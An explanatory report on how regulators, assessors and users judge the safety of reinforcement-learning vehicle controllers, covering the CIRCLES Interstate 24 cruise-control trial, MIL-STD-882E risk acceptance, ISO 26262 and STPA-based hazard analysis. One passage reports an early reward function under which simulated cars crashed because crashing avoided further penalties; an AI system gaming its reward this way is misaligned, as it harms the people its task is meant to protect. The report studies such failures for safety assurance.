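# How regulators, acceptance authorities and users can assess the safety risk of vehicle subsystems trained by reinforcement learning

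## What a learned controller is, and what outsiders can see of it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The software tries actions, a formula scores the results, and a training algorithm adjusts the software so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers can build parts of a vehicle this way, such as speed, steering and flight controllers. A learned controller is a part whose actions follow a rule that came from this training and that nobody wrote down. Before the vehicle goes into service, someone other than the developer usually has to judge whether the remaining danger is small enough to accept. This may be an official who approves car models for sale, an officer who accepts equipment for an army, a fleet manager deciding whether to buy, or the driver.

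### A cruise controller, part by part

In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities, car makers and a state transport department, put about 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The cars were meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, the slowdowns that run through dense traffic for no visible reason. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned cruise controller.

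Every tenth of a second the software receives an observation, which is a small set of numbers: the car's speed and recent accelerations, a target speed from a central server that tracks traffic further down the road, a flag for whether another car is within about 80 metres ahead, and the current cruise-control settings. The software then outputs an action, which consists of two settings. One is the cruise control's maximum speed, and the other is the gap it should keep (one, two or three bars on the dashboard, or roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds behind the car in front). The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it consists of two neural networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training.

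The reward function scores each step of driving:

reward = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v\*)² − c₃E − c₄G

In this formula, a is the car's acceleration, v its speed, v\* the server's target speed, and E the average fuel use of the car and the human-driven cars behind it. G equals 1 when the gap to the car ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weight of each fault.

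The team trained the controller in a simulator. A lead car replayed speeds recorded from human drives on the same motorway, the learning car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the learning car. The training algorithm runs the current policy, adds up the reward from each run, and adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high totals become more probable. It also limits how much each update can change the policy. The goal is the policy with the highest expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

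The team then exported the finished networks to a standard file format and loaded them onto a small computer in each car. The computer changed the settings of the factory cruise control, which still did the accelerating and braking. The team relied on the cruise control's built-in safety behaviour to protect the people inside.

RL trained the whole policy in this project, but the policy was only one layer of the controller, with the server above it and the factory system below. The same researchers had earlier run four RL-controlled cars on the same motorway, also using a policy trained entirely by RL. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes a test in which researchers trained a roundabout policy in simulation and moved it to a scaled-down testbed without further training. Adding random noise to the observations and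 actions during training cut travel time by 5% compared with a policy trained without noise.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a controller for a simulated delivery drone's entire flight, from take-off to landing, over 20 million time steps.

RL can also refine a model that first learned in another way, such as by copying human drivers. CIRCLES built an alternative controller by training it to imitate a hand-designed one, but left it out of the road test. If a developer combines imitation and RL, an assessor needs the records of both stages, because a fault in the copied behaviour can remain after the refinement.

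### Frozen policies and policies that go on learning

The policy in the CIRCLES cars was frozen, meaning that its weights did not change on the road. A frozen policy performs the same calculation on the same observation throughout its service. A policy that continues learning adjusts its weights from experience in use, so evidence gathered before release may no longer describe the policy in the vehicle.

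Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) note in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that developers may train a policy further on the physical vehicle after simulation, because the simulator and the vehicle never match exactly. If the developer then freezes the policy, the assessor can still test the final version, but has to include the real-world training in its training history.

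An assessor who accepts a frozen policy accepts one version of it and one version of the code around it, and developers may later replace either. During the test week, the CIRCLES team ran a "production" version of the controller each day and tried out "experimental" versions for the next. Earlier test drives had already revealed numerous bugs, some in the ordinary code around the network. One check, meant to switch the controller on only when the car was heading west, failed in standstill traffic because of small errors in the satellite position. The team had replaced it with a different method by the end of the test.

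### Why the usual checks do not carry over

Jang and colleagues also describe a hand-written alternative, the FollowerStopper, which an earlier ring-road experiment used to calm traffic. It commands a full stop when the gap to the car ahead falls below a threshold. The threshold is 4.5 metres, plus the square of the closing speed (in metres per second) divided by 3. If the car is closing at 3 m/s, the threshold is 7.5 metres. An assessor can calculate the threshold for any closing speed and judge whether it is large enough, but cannot read such a rule from the weights of a learned policy. In larger conventional systems, as Senczyszyn and colleagues point out, engineers can verify perception, path planning and motor control separately, each against its own objectives.

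Opaque weights are a problem with any neural network, but RL adds others. In supervised learning, the more familiar method, developers train a network on examples with known answers, such as photographs marked "stop sign". The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that these examples take the place of a written specification. They are an incomplete specification, but an assessor can hold some back from training and count the network's errors on them.

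RL usually has no such answer key. Nobody can say what the correct speed setting was at a given moment in dense traffic. Imrie and colleagues argue that usually nobody involved knows which actions are good in which situations, since the training is meant to discover this. They conclude that assessors have to judge whole sequences of actions. A speed setting that looks harmless by itself may lead to trouble over the next ten seconds.

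The policy's actions also change the situations it faces. A car that leaves a longer gap gives drivers in the next lane room to cut in, and the policy then has to respond. Recorded traffic is a much weaker test once the policy acts differently from the recorded driver. So the CIRCLES researchers added a lane-changing model to their simulator to see how the controller handled cars entering and leaving its lane.

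Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that in RL the reward function implicitly defines all of the policy's objectives, including safety. The CIRCLES reward formula has no term for collisions. The closest is a penalty for a bad gap. An early version lacked even that, and simulated cars crashed because crashing avoided further penalties. Whether the lack of a collision term matters in the final version can't be determined from the formula, because it depends largely on the factory cruise control underneath.

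Rare situations are the hardest part, because a policy learns from the states that occur in training, and dangerous ones may never have come up. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, expect systems in the field to have to act in states they have never experienced. A neural network returns an action for any input, and nothing in the action shows whether the input was unfamiliar. The CIRCLES recordings ranged from stationary queues to free-flowing traffic, but they came from a single 14.5-kilometre stretch of road.

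All this matters more when the policy controls more of the vehicle. The CIRCLES policy could only choose one of three gaps and a speed setting that the surrounding code kept between 20 and 73 mph. A policy that steers or flies can do far more harm with one bad action. Imrie and colleagues point out that when RL controls the entire vehicle, the safety requirements for the policy and the vehicle are the same.

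### Hazard, risk and what counts as acceptable

Safety engineers use "hazard" in two slightly different ways. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) defines it as a potential source of harm, such as high-pressure gas in a canister. Senczyszyn and colleagues use it more narrowly, to mean a state of the system that leads to loss in some worst-case surroundings. The narrower sense suits vehicles better. For example, being too close to the car ahead for the current speed is a hazard because, although harmless by itself, it causes harm if the car ahead brakes hard.

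Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In the canister example, stronger metal lowers the risk of a rupture, and a pressure-release valve lowers it further. The residual risk is what remains after all such measures are in place, and it is never quite zero. For the learned cruise controller, the measures include the limits on the speed setting, the factory system and a driver ready to brake. An acceptance authority is the official or body that decides whether to accept the residual risk.

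Bragg, an engineer at the missile maker MBDA, and Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, were early in asking what "acceptably safe" could mean for RL. They sketched a safety case, that is, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It rests on four claims:

- the system is safe as it currently stands;
- when it learns and changes its behaviour, the change brings in no new hazardous behaviour;
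- if it cannot change safely, it can move safely into a fail-safe state;
- the fail-safe state is itself safe.

Bragg and Habli do not specify what evidence would support each of the four claims, and they propose no numerical threshold. They were considering a system that keeps learning in service. For a frozen policy, the claim about safe change applies only when the software is updated.

They also saw a dilemma in training. A system that is forbidden from ever doing anything wrong may never learn which course is safest, but one that is left free may do harm while it learns. Training in a simulator removes most of this dilemma for frozen policies, since a simulated crash hurts nobody, but the evidence then depends on how well the simulator matches the road.

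They also asked whether the benefits of an RL system outweigh its safety risks, and whether that would be a sufficient test. An acceptance authority that reasons this way has to examine the benefits as closely as the risks. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports fuel savings of over 15% with only 4% of the cars automated. The figure comes from a one-lane simulation that replayed recorded traffic with many stop-and-go waves, so it is weak support for accepting a risk on a real motorway.

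### Who can see what

Five parties have a stake in the decision: the developer, the assessor (who examines the evidence independently of the developer), the acceptance authority, the user, and everyone else on the road. What each can see depends on contracts, local law and how much the developer is willing to disclose. The table shows what each party's role normally allows it to see, though a particular contract or approval rule may give it access to more.

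| | Developer | Assessor | Acceptance authority | User | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, but hard to interpret | Only by agreement | Rarely | No | No |
| Reward function | Yes | By agreement | A description at most | No | No |
| Training logs | Yes | By agreement | A summary | No | No |
| Simulator | Yes | By agreement, or only its results | Results only | No | No |
| Test results | Yes | Yes, and may run own tests | Yes, often through the assessor | What the developer publishes | What the developer publishes |
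| Field data | Whatever the vehicles send back | What the developer passes on | Reports | Own vehicle only | What they witness |

Even the developer's column has gaps. Senczyszyn and colleagues concede that nobody can fully interpret a neural network's decisions, and that an analyst can at best find statistical links between conditions and unsafe behaviour. Developers who build on another company's parts also have only a partial view of those parts. The CIRCLES team, for example, trained its policy against an approximate model of the factory cruise control.

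For an assessor, the main distinction is between white-box techniques, which need the source code or a model of the system, and black-box techniques, which need only its inputs and outputs. Ellis and colleagues, who draw this distinction, consider white-box methods better for single components and black-box methods often better for whole systems. On this view, lack of access hinders an assessor more when assessing a component than when assessing a whole system.

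An assessor who wants more information can at least ask for specific documents. The procedure of Imrie and colleagues has developers produce a training plan, a development log, internal test results, a separate verification log and a log of erroneous behaviour. A team independent of the developers writes the verification plan, and the National Academies also want separate people to do the checking with their own data. If that team works for the same company, though, it is still not independent of the company.

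The dashboard of a CIRCLES car showed the driver the policy's actions as a green number for the speed setting and up to three green bars for the gap. It did not show the reasons for them, such as the server's target speed. Drivers could still report what they felt, and their feedback led to the limits on how far the speed setting could differ from the car's recent average speed.

People outside the project had less information. Public accounts disagree about which cars took part. Jang and colleagues write of 100 Nissan Rogues in one place and nearly 100 vehicles in another, while Rutgers–Camden's *Driving Innovation* lists Rogues, Toyota RAV4s and a Cadillac XT5. The reward function counted the fuel use of the motorists behind those cars. They were also part of the evaluation, because the team treated driving on the open road as its final test set. These motorists could not tell which of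 the cars around them had a learned controller.

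## How the decision to accept a risk is made

An acceptance authority needs a rule for deciding, from the evidence, whether to accept a learned controller. One of the most explicit is in the US Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), which covers hardware and software of every kind. Standards for road vehicles leave more of the decision open, and engineers and lawyers still disagree about how safe is safe enough.

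### Severity, probability and the matrix

Engineers working to 882E list a system's hazards and rate the severity and probability of the mishap that each could lead to. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. It is marginal if it could cause lost working days or $100,000 of damage, and anything less is negligible. Catastrophic is the highest category, so a controller that could kill one soldier gets the same severity rating as one that could kill forty.

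The probability levels run from "frequent" to "improbable", and their binding definitions are in words. A frequent mishap is likely to happen often in the life of an item, while a remote one is unlikely but possible in that time. A further level, "eliminated", applies only when the hazard has been removed. Training people or giving them warnings never justifies this level, so it cannot be assigned to a hazard when the main protection is an attentive driver.

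An appendix attaches numbers to the levels, as guidance only. A committee settled the boundaries, and the one-in-a-million limit came from munitions work, so an assessor should not read them as a measured limit of what people tolerate. The matrix combines the two ratings, here with the appendix's numbers:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
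| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill is rated at least Medium unless the designers eliminate it. The level determines who must accept the risk, but no level is forbidden. A system with a High risk can still go into service if a senior enough official signs for it.

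Before anyone accepts a risk, the developer is supposed to reduce it, and MIL-STD-882E ranks the ways to do so. The first choice is to design the hazard out, then to change the design so that the mishap is less likely or less severe, then to add engineered safety features, and then warning devices. Signs, procedures and training come last, and the Department of Defense advises against relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. A learned steering controller would therefore be hard to defend if its only protection were a driver trained to catch its mistakes.

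### Who signs, and who can object

The standard leaves separate instructions to set who can accept each level of risk. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) assigns High risks to the component acquisition executive, the top procurement official of a service such as the Army. Serious risks go to someone at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and Medium and Low risks go to the manager of the individual programme. These officials must decide whether to accept a risk before the system exposes people to the hazard.

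AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) states that the Air Force's program executive officers became portfolio acquisition executives on 4 July 2026. These executives presumably now accept the Serious risks. The reform is meant to speed up deliveries, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*, so the official who accepts Serious risks would also be under pressure to deliver quickly.

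Before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, the user representative, which is a command or agency and not an individual driver, must formally concur. When a system enters service, the representative is the command officially designated to represent future users. During tests, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment at risk. In both cases, it acts at the same rank as the acceptance authority. According to *ESOH Risk Management for Fielded Systems* (Forbes, 2015), the Air Force reasons that users must be able to prevent a risk's acceptance because operators and maintainers will live with it and the procurement officials will not.

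The users' power to object has limits. As Forbes explains, operational commanders may accept operational risks without consulting the procurement side. If the acquisition executive and the user representative fail to agree on a High risk in an aircraft fleet, each commander decides whether to ground their own part of the fleet or keep flying it. Engineers must consider hazards to the public, but nobody concurs on the public's behalf. If an army drove a convoy truck with a learned subsystem on an ordinary road, the motorists around it would share the risk but have no representative in the decision.

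The value of users' concurrence also depends on what they know. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a study by Navy safety and research staff, describes the combat user of a weapon system with learned software as someone who assumes that the system is safe and does not know how little safety analysis it has had. A command that lacks this knowledge can concur in good faith without adding a real check.

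An acceptance covers one configuration of the system, and the government must keep the record of that configuration for the system's life. For a learned controller, the record would have to include the weights. If later experience shows that a risk is higher than the authority believed, someone has to accept the revised risk. Forbes points out that this rule created an impossible situation for systems already in use, because the services had to obtain instant acceptance or stop using the whole fleet. The Air Force changed its policy in 2015, and a programme manager who finds a High risk that nobody has accepted must now report it within 24 hours. The report triggers an interim acceptance, typically for several days, unless the acquisition executive or the user representative objects.

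Every vehicle running the same version of a learned controller has the same policy, so a newly discovered flaw affects all of them at once. The vehicles normally keep operating during the first days after the discovery.

### Whether 882E is still the standard

MIL-STD-882E is still current, with one amendment. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 of 27 September 2023 as the current version. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, link this change to a Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm. They also report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering civilian standards as well. A successor, 882F, was possible but still needed approval. Hales (2023) explains that a replacement would have to meet all ten of the standard's core criteria, one of which includes a formal requirement for risk acceptance. There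 is no sign that 882F has appeared since.

In May 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, a set of local rules for a test complex, still referred to 882E with Change 1. A risk rated Serious under 882E is only Medium in the complex's own matrix, so an assessor should ask which matrix a rating comes from. The complex's commander can also approve a High risk without first consulting anyone outside the complex.

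### One failure rate, two ratings

Suppose that testing has put the chance of a catastrophic failure in a learned flight controller at 3 in 10,000 per mission, and that each aircraft will fly 1,000 missions. If every mission carries the same independent chance, the probability of at least one such failure in the life of an aircraft is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

The matrix's rows describe probability over the life of an item. Over that life, the probability is 26%, which is Frequent, so with catastrophic severity the risk is High. An analyst who applies the figure of 0.0003 directly would rate the probability Remote and the risk Serious. This mistake understates the probability by a factor of more than 800 but lowers the rating by only one level, so it is easy to miss. It also sends the decision to a less senior official.

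To qualify as Remote over 1,000 missions, the controller could fail catastrophically no more than about once in a million missions. That failure rate is about 300 times lower than its current one.

Per-mission figures are legitimate in themselves, since the appendix allows a programme to count mishaps per flight hour, per mile, per missile firing or per year of service. The probability levels must then use the same unit, and 882E requires the programme to document its numerical definitions. An assessor given a rating of "remote" should first ask for its numerical definition.

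The assumption of equal, independent chances may also be wrong, because a learned policy may fail mainly in conditions that were rare in its training. If one aircraft in ten flew all the dangerous missions, the same fleet average would mean 3 failures per 1,000 missions for those aircraft, and a lifetime probability of failure of about 95%. The rest would face no danger from this fault, and the fleet average would not show the difference.

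### Software control and level of rigour

Often there is no credible failure probability to put into the matrix. The Department of Defense concedes in 882E that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine and cannot come from historical data. So the standard adds a separate rating for software, which combines the severity of the possible mishap with the amount of control the software has. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5. The index determines the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the programme must carry out. For a catastrophic hazard, it works out like this:

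| Control category | What the software does | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Acts with no possibility of safe intervention | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Acts, but independent mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | The same |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with several independent protections | 2 | The same, without code analysis |
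| 4, influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| 5, no safety impact | Has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | 5 | None |

A low index number means that the software needs more scrutiny, not that it is dangerous. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to the system's risk as High. The programme manager then has to either pay for the missing work or prepare the case for accepting a High risk.

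Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that the work at index 1 is probably impossible to complete for learned software. With ordinary software, engineers review the code and measure how thoroughly their tests exercise it. One such measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome by itself. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, and its code is mostly the same arithmetic repeated, so a few tests can run every line and show almost nothing about how the policy will behave in a new situation. Testing every possible input is feasible in theory for some designs, but Nagy and Sivapragasam consider the computing time prohibitive even for small systems.

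They advise giving learned software less control. With independent protections around it, a function can move to category 3, and code analysis is no longer mandatory. They acknowledge that in many applications the learned part is the only one that processes the data and makes decisions. Index 2 also still requires a design analysis, and their study leaves open what analysing a design or its code would mean when the developers themselves have a limited understanding of how the network works. In practice, most of the safety argument then has to rest on the independent protections.

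Another appendix to 882E gives an example of how to rate software risk by counting these protections. A software defect that can lead directly to a catastrophic mishap, or that leaves no working interlock, is a High risk. If one independent interlock or human action remains to prevent the mishap, the risk is Serious. With two it is Medium, and with three it is Low. The learned cruise controller on Interstate 24 had a factory cruise control underneath it and a driver behind the wheel. If both count as independent and both work, a defect in the policy is a Medium risk. If the factory system cannot brake hard enough in some situation, only the driver is left, and the risk rises to Serious. This method suits an assessor with no access to the weights, provided that the protections are independent.

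On its system safety page, the Department of Defense says the discipline must be developed further for autonomous systems and AI. Doctoral research completed in 2023 tries to do this for RL, with new rigour tasks that supplement those in existing standards and a metric for whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The proposal addresses known dangers with deterministic analysis and a hazard analysis that identifies countermeasures, and relies on a rigorous development process for dangers nobody has found yet. Careful development probably makes hidden faults rarer, but a record of it cannot show how much rarer. An acceptance authority could therefore use such a metric to turn away a careless developer, but not to pick a row of the matrix.

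### Road vehicles: integrity levels and unreasonable risk

*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) observes that 882E gives little guidance on which countermeasures suit which level of risk, and proposes that military programmes borrow from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics and software. Users of ISO 26262 rate each hazardous event for severity (S, up to 3), for how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter (exposure, E, up to 4), and for how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm (controllability, C, up to 3). Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. If every rating is at least 1, the level depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary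 quality management.

If a learned steering controller could swerve into oncoming traffic, the hazard has a severity of 3 and an exposure of 4. It is rated ASIL D if nobody in the car is ready to take over (controllability 3), but ASIL B if practically every driver could correct the swerve (controllability 1). The developer's assumption about the driver can therefore change the rating by two levels, so an assessor should ask what evidence supports it.

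An ASIL determines how rigorously software must be developed, but it doesn't limit how often the software may fail, because the numerical targets in ISO 26262 apply to random hardware faults. For ASIL D, the standard strongly recommends the same coverage measure that means so little for a neural network. The problem that the Navy staff describe therefore exists in cars too.

A learned controller can also cause a crash when nothing has malfunctioned, because the network can compute its output correctly and the resulting action can still be wrong for the situation. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases, which it calls functional insufficiencies, as well as foreseeable misuse by people. Its aim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which the car industry defines as risk that society's moral ideas do not allow in a given context. The developer has to turn this into an acceptance criterion,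 such as a maximum rate of injury crashes per hour of driving, and then into a validation target, such as a number of test hours without a certain event. The standard mentions several established principles for choosing the criterion but does not prescribe the criterion itself, so two developers can both follow the standard and aim for different levels of safety. An assessor therefore has to examine the criterion as well as the evidence that the vehicle meets it.

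### Three yardsticks

A controller could be accepted if its rate of traffic deaths is lower than that of human drivers, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. A fair baseline comes from similar vehicles on the same roads. The US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles includes drunk drivers, old cars and icy country roads, so a new vehicle that operates only in good weather should easily beat it.

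The "competent and careful driver" standard, which appears in UN rules for automated driving, applies to single situations. The assessor asks whether a skilled, attentive driver would have avoided a particular crash. This can be assessed in a simulator or on a test track, long before there are any death statistics. But it requires a model of the careful driver, and someone has to justify the model's assumptions about reaction time and braking. The standard also does not measure how often difficult situations occur.

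"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle from British safety law, requires the people responsible for a risk to keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the safety it would bring. 882E is more lenient on developers, who must reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. Under ALARP, a tight schedule would be a poor reason for leaving out a cheap protection. ALARP is harder to apply to training, because a developer can nearly always train a policy for longer, and each extra round may create new faults while removing old ones.

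These criteria can give different results for the same vehicle. A controller might cause half as many deaths per mile as comparable human drivers, but all of its fatal crashes might be collisions with parked fire engines. It would meet the average-driver criterion but fail the careful-driver test, because any attentive person would have seen the fire engine. If a modest extra sensor would prevent these crashes, the controller would also fail ALARP.

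### Fewer deaths overall, and the objections

People who would approve this controller anyway have a strong argument. Roughly 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If automated vehicles did all the driving and reduced deaths by a tenth, about 4,000 fewer people would die each year. Each year spent waiting for a better version would therefore mean about 4,000 avoidable deaths, even if some of the crashes that automated vehicles still caused looked foolish.

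Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen object that nobody can measure this benefit early on, when the authority has to decide. In a year, a fleet of 300 vehicles driving 50,000 miles each covers 15 million miles. Human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths over that distance, so a year without a fatal crash does not prove that the vehicles are safer. The authority therefore has to rely on a forecast. If the developer then replaces the policy, the miles already driven become weaker evidence of the vehicles' safety.

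Koopman and Widen also object that total deaths do not show who bears the risk. Suppose that 100 people die each year in a region, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. Automated vehicles cut the deaths in cars to 40 but raise those on foot to 35. Total deaths fall by a quarter, but deaths rise by 75% among pedestrians, who never chose the technology and gain least from it. In military procedure, the user representative gives at least some of the people exposed to a risk a formal say in the decision, but pedestrians have no direct equivalent when an authority approves a car.

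Supporters of the net measure can correctly reply that human drivers go on killing people while the authorities wait for data. This is a good reason to allow a small, closely monitored fleet, but a much weaker reason to approve a large one based on a forecast. Even perfect data would not resolve the objection about who bears the risk. An authority can address this objection by requiring separate figures for occupants, pedestrians and cyclists, and by refusing to approve a vehicle that makes any of these groups clearly worse off.

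For the first approval, the careful-driver test and ALARP are more useful than the total number of deaths, because an assessor can apply both before anyone has died. The total becomes a reliable test only after the fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles, and only if the developer has not changed the policy so much that a different controller effectively drove the early miles.

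## How hazards are found in a controller that cannot be taken apart

The 882E matrix can be used to rate only hazards that someone has listed. Engineers have traditionally drawn up such lists by looking for failures. They work backwards from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it (fault tree analysis), or forwards from each part's possible failures to their effects (failure mode and effects analysis). Both methods need a system with separate parts, and can miss accidents in which every part does what its designers intended.

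*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no component failed. As the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, sensors in its feet picked up the vibration and briefly signalled a touchdown. The computer shut down the engines, as specified, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 km/h.

### Losses, hazards and unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for anticipating such accidents. Analysts treat safety as a control problem, so they look for wrong, missing or badly executed commands as well as broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps and illustrates them with an airliner's automatic brakes.

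Analysts begin with the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft. They then derive hazards from these losses, assuming worst-case surroundings. One hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Analysts invert each hazard to get a constraint that the system must satisfy, in this case keeping a safe distance.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can command each part and what information comes back. In this diagram, the pilots are above the brake computer, which is above the brakes. Commands travel down, and wheel speeds and fault warnings travel back up.

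In the third step, the analysts go through every command in the diagram and look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- the controller does not give it when it is needed (no braking after landing);
- the controller gives it when it is dangerous, or in the wrong strength or direction (braking during take-off);
- the command comes too early, too late or out of order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long.

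Each entry must state the situation that makes the action unsafe, because braking is only dangerous at certain times.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might occur. For example, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The brake computer then registers that the aircraft has stopped and does not brake. Designers can fix this once they know about it.

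Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard should catch it. This is stricter than the example in 882E that lowers a software risk for each independent interlock. An assessor can use both by requiring the full list before giving credit for safeguards. For the cruise controller on Interstate 24, the list should include choosing the shortest gap behind a braking car, regardless of how the factory system would respond.

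Mutuel presents the method to the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, as a technique for evaluating AI systems, though not "a complete solution". Her example for a helicopter programme includes noncombatants among the people whose losses matter, so the analysis at least considers them, although nobody represents them when an official accepts the risk.

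### Where the second step fails

A conventional drone might have separate software for navigation, obstacle avoidance and stability, each with its own box in the control structure. A single network that turns sensor readings directly into flight commands has only one box.

Analysts can still start by treating the network as a single controller, since Leveson and Thomas require only one controller, one control action and one controlled process. They can then study what might go wrong around the network, such as late sensor readings, a jammed actuator or a confusing instruction from the operator. For a policy with a narrow job, such as a cruise controller, this may cover much of the danger.

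Whether a flight command is unsafe depends on position, speed, wind and nearby obstacles together, and Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that analysing every combination quickly becomes intractable. The last step is also harder with a neural network. An analyst can trace the brake fault to a false reading of the aircraft's speed, but a network has no labelled place where it stores such a reading.

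Most earlier work did not address this problem. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts, and all of them took a whole component as the smallest unit of analysis. Only two also modelled how the developers had built it.

Qi and colleagues propose two extensions to the diagram and try them on an emergency brake trained by RL. The first adds the development process, so that the developer becomes a controller who can act unsafely by writing an incomplete reward function. This gives an assessor specific things to look for in the training record. The second adds the layers of the network. It is less useful, because it leads to entries such as a layer that extracts too little information, with no road situation attached. One cause they list, poor generalisation, could apply to any network. They rated the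 method themselves, as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but also slower and costlier.

### Dividing the mission

RL-STPA divides the mission into phases instead of dividing the network. Senczyszyn and colleagues train the policy on the complete task and then test it on one phase at a time. An analyst can find the phases by following the mission in time, by asking experts, or, given access to the network, by grouping situations in which its internal activity looks similar.

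Within each phase, the testers disturb the simulation and watch what the policy does. The proposed disturbances are noisy sensors, a partly blocked field of view, late readings, slow or noisy actuators, wind, fog and moving obstacles. The testers record when the vehicle enters a hazardous situation, identify the unsafe actions, and look for conditions associated with them. They then either restrict the vehicle to conditions it handled safely or change the training and test again.

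Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA before the design exists, with analysts reasoning from a diagram. In RL-STPA, the loss scenarios come from experiments on a finished policy. An assessor without access to the weights could therefore run the tests independently, given the simulator and a copy of the policy that accepts inputs. But a designer cannot tell what to repair from a finding such as "it fails in strong wind", so the usual remedy is more training.

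The number of tests also grows fast. Eight disturbances at five levels each give 390,625 combinations, and running each combination 20 times would take nearly 8 million simulated flights for one phase. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose concentrating the tests on critical regions, but somebody has to decide which regions are critical.

### The drone study

The demonstration uses a simulated quadrotor that delivers a package in a forest. It may fly at up to 15 m/s, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and must drop the package within 0.5 metres of the target. The hazards listed are breaching the minimum separation, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

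The 20 million training steps used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm. The mission was then divided into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover only the obstacle avoidance test, in which the drone starts at a fixed distance from an obstacle and has to reach the same distance on the far side.

| Obstacle | Wind | Success | 0.25 m separation |
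|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% | Breached |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% | Not reported |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% | Not reported |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% | Breached |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% | Not reported |
| Three trees | None | 90% | Breached several times |

Senczyszyn and colleagues report flying 20 runs in each of three conditions, which were one tree in still air, three trees, and one tree in a 9 m/s wind. The other percentages are also multiples of five, which fits 20 runs each. Twenty runs are enough to expose a common failure but far too few to show that failures are rare.

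The policy scored perfectly in still air with one tree but failed in nearly half the runs in a 9 m/s wind. A developer who had tested only the first condition would have missed these failures. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute them mainly to avoidance that was either too weak or too strong. With three trees, it was too weak.

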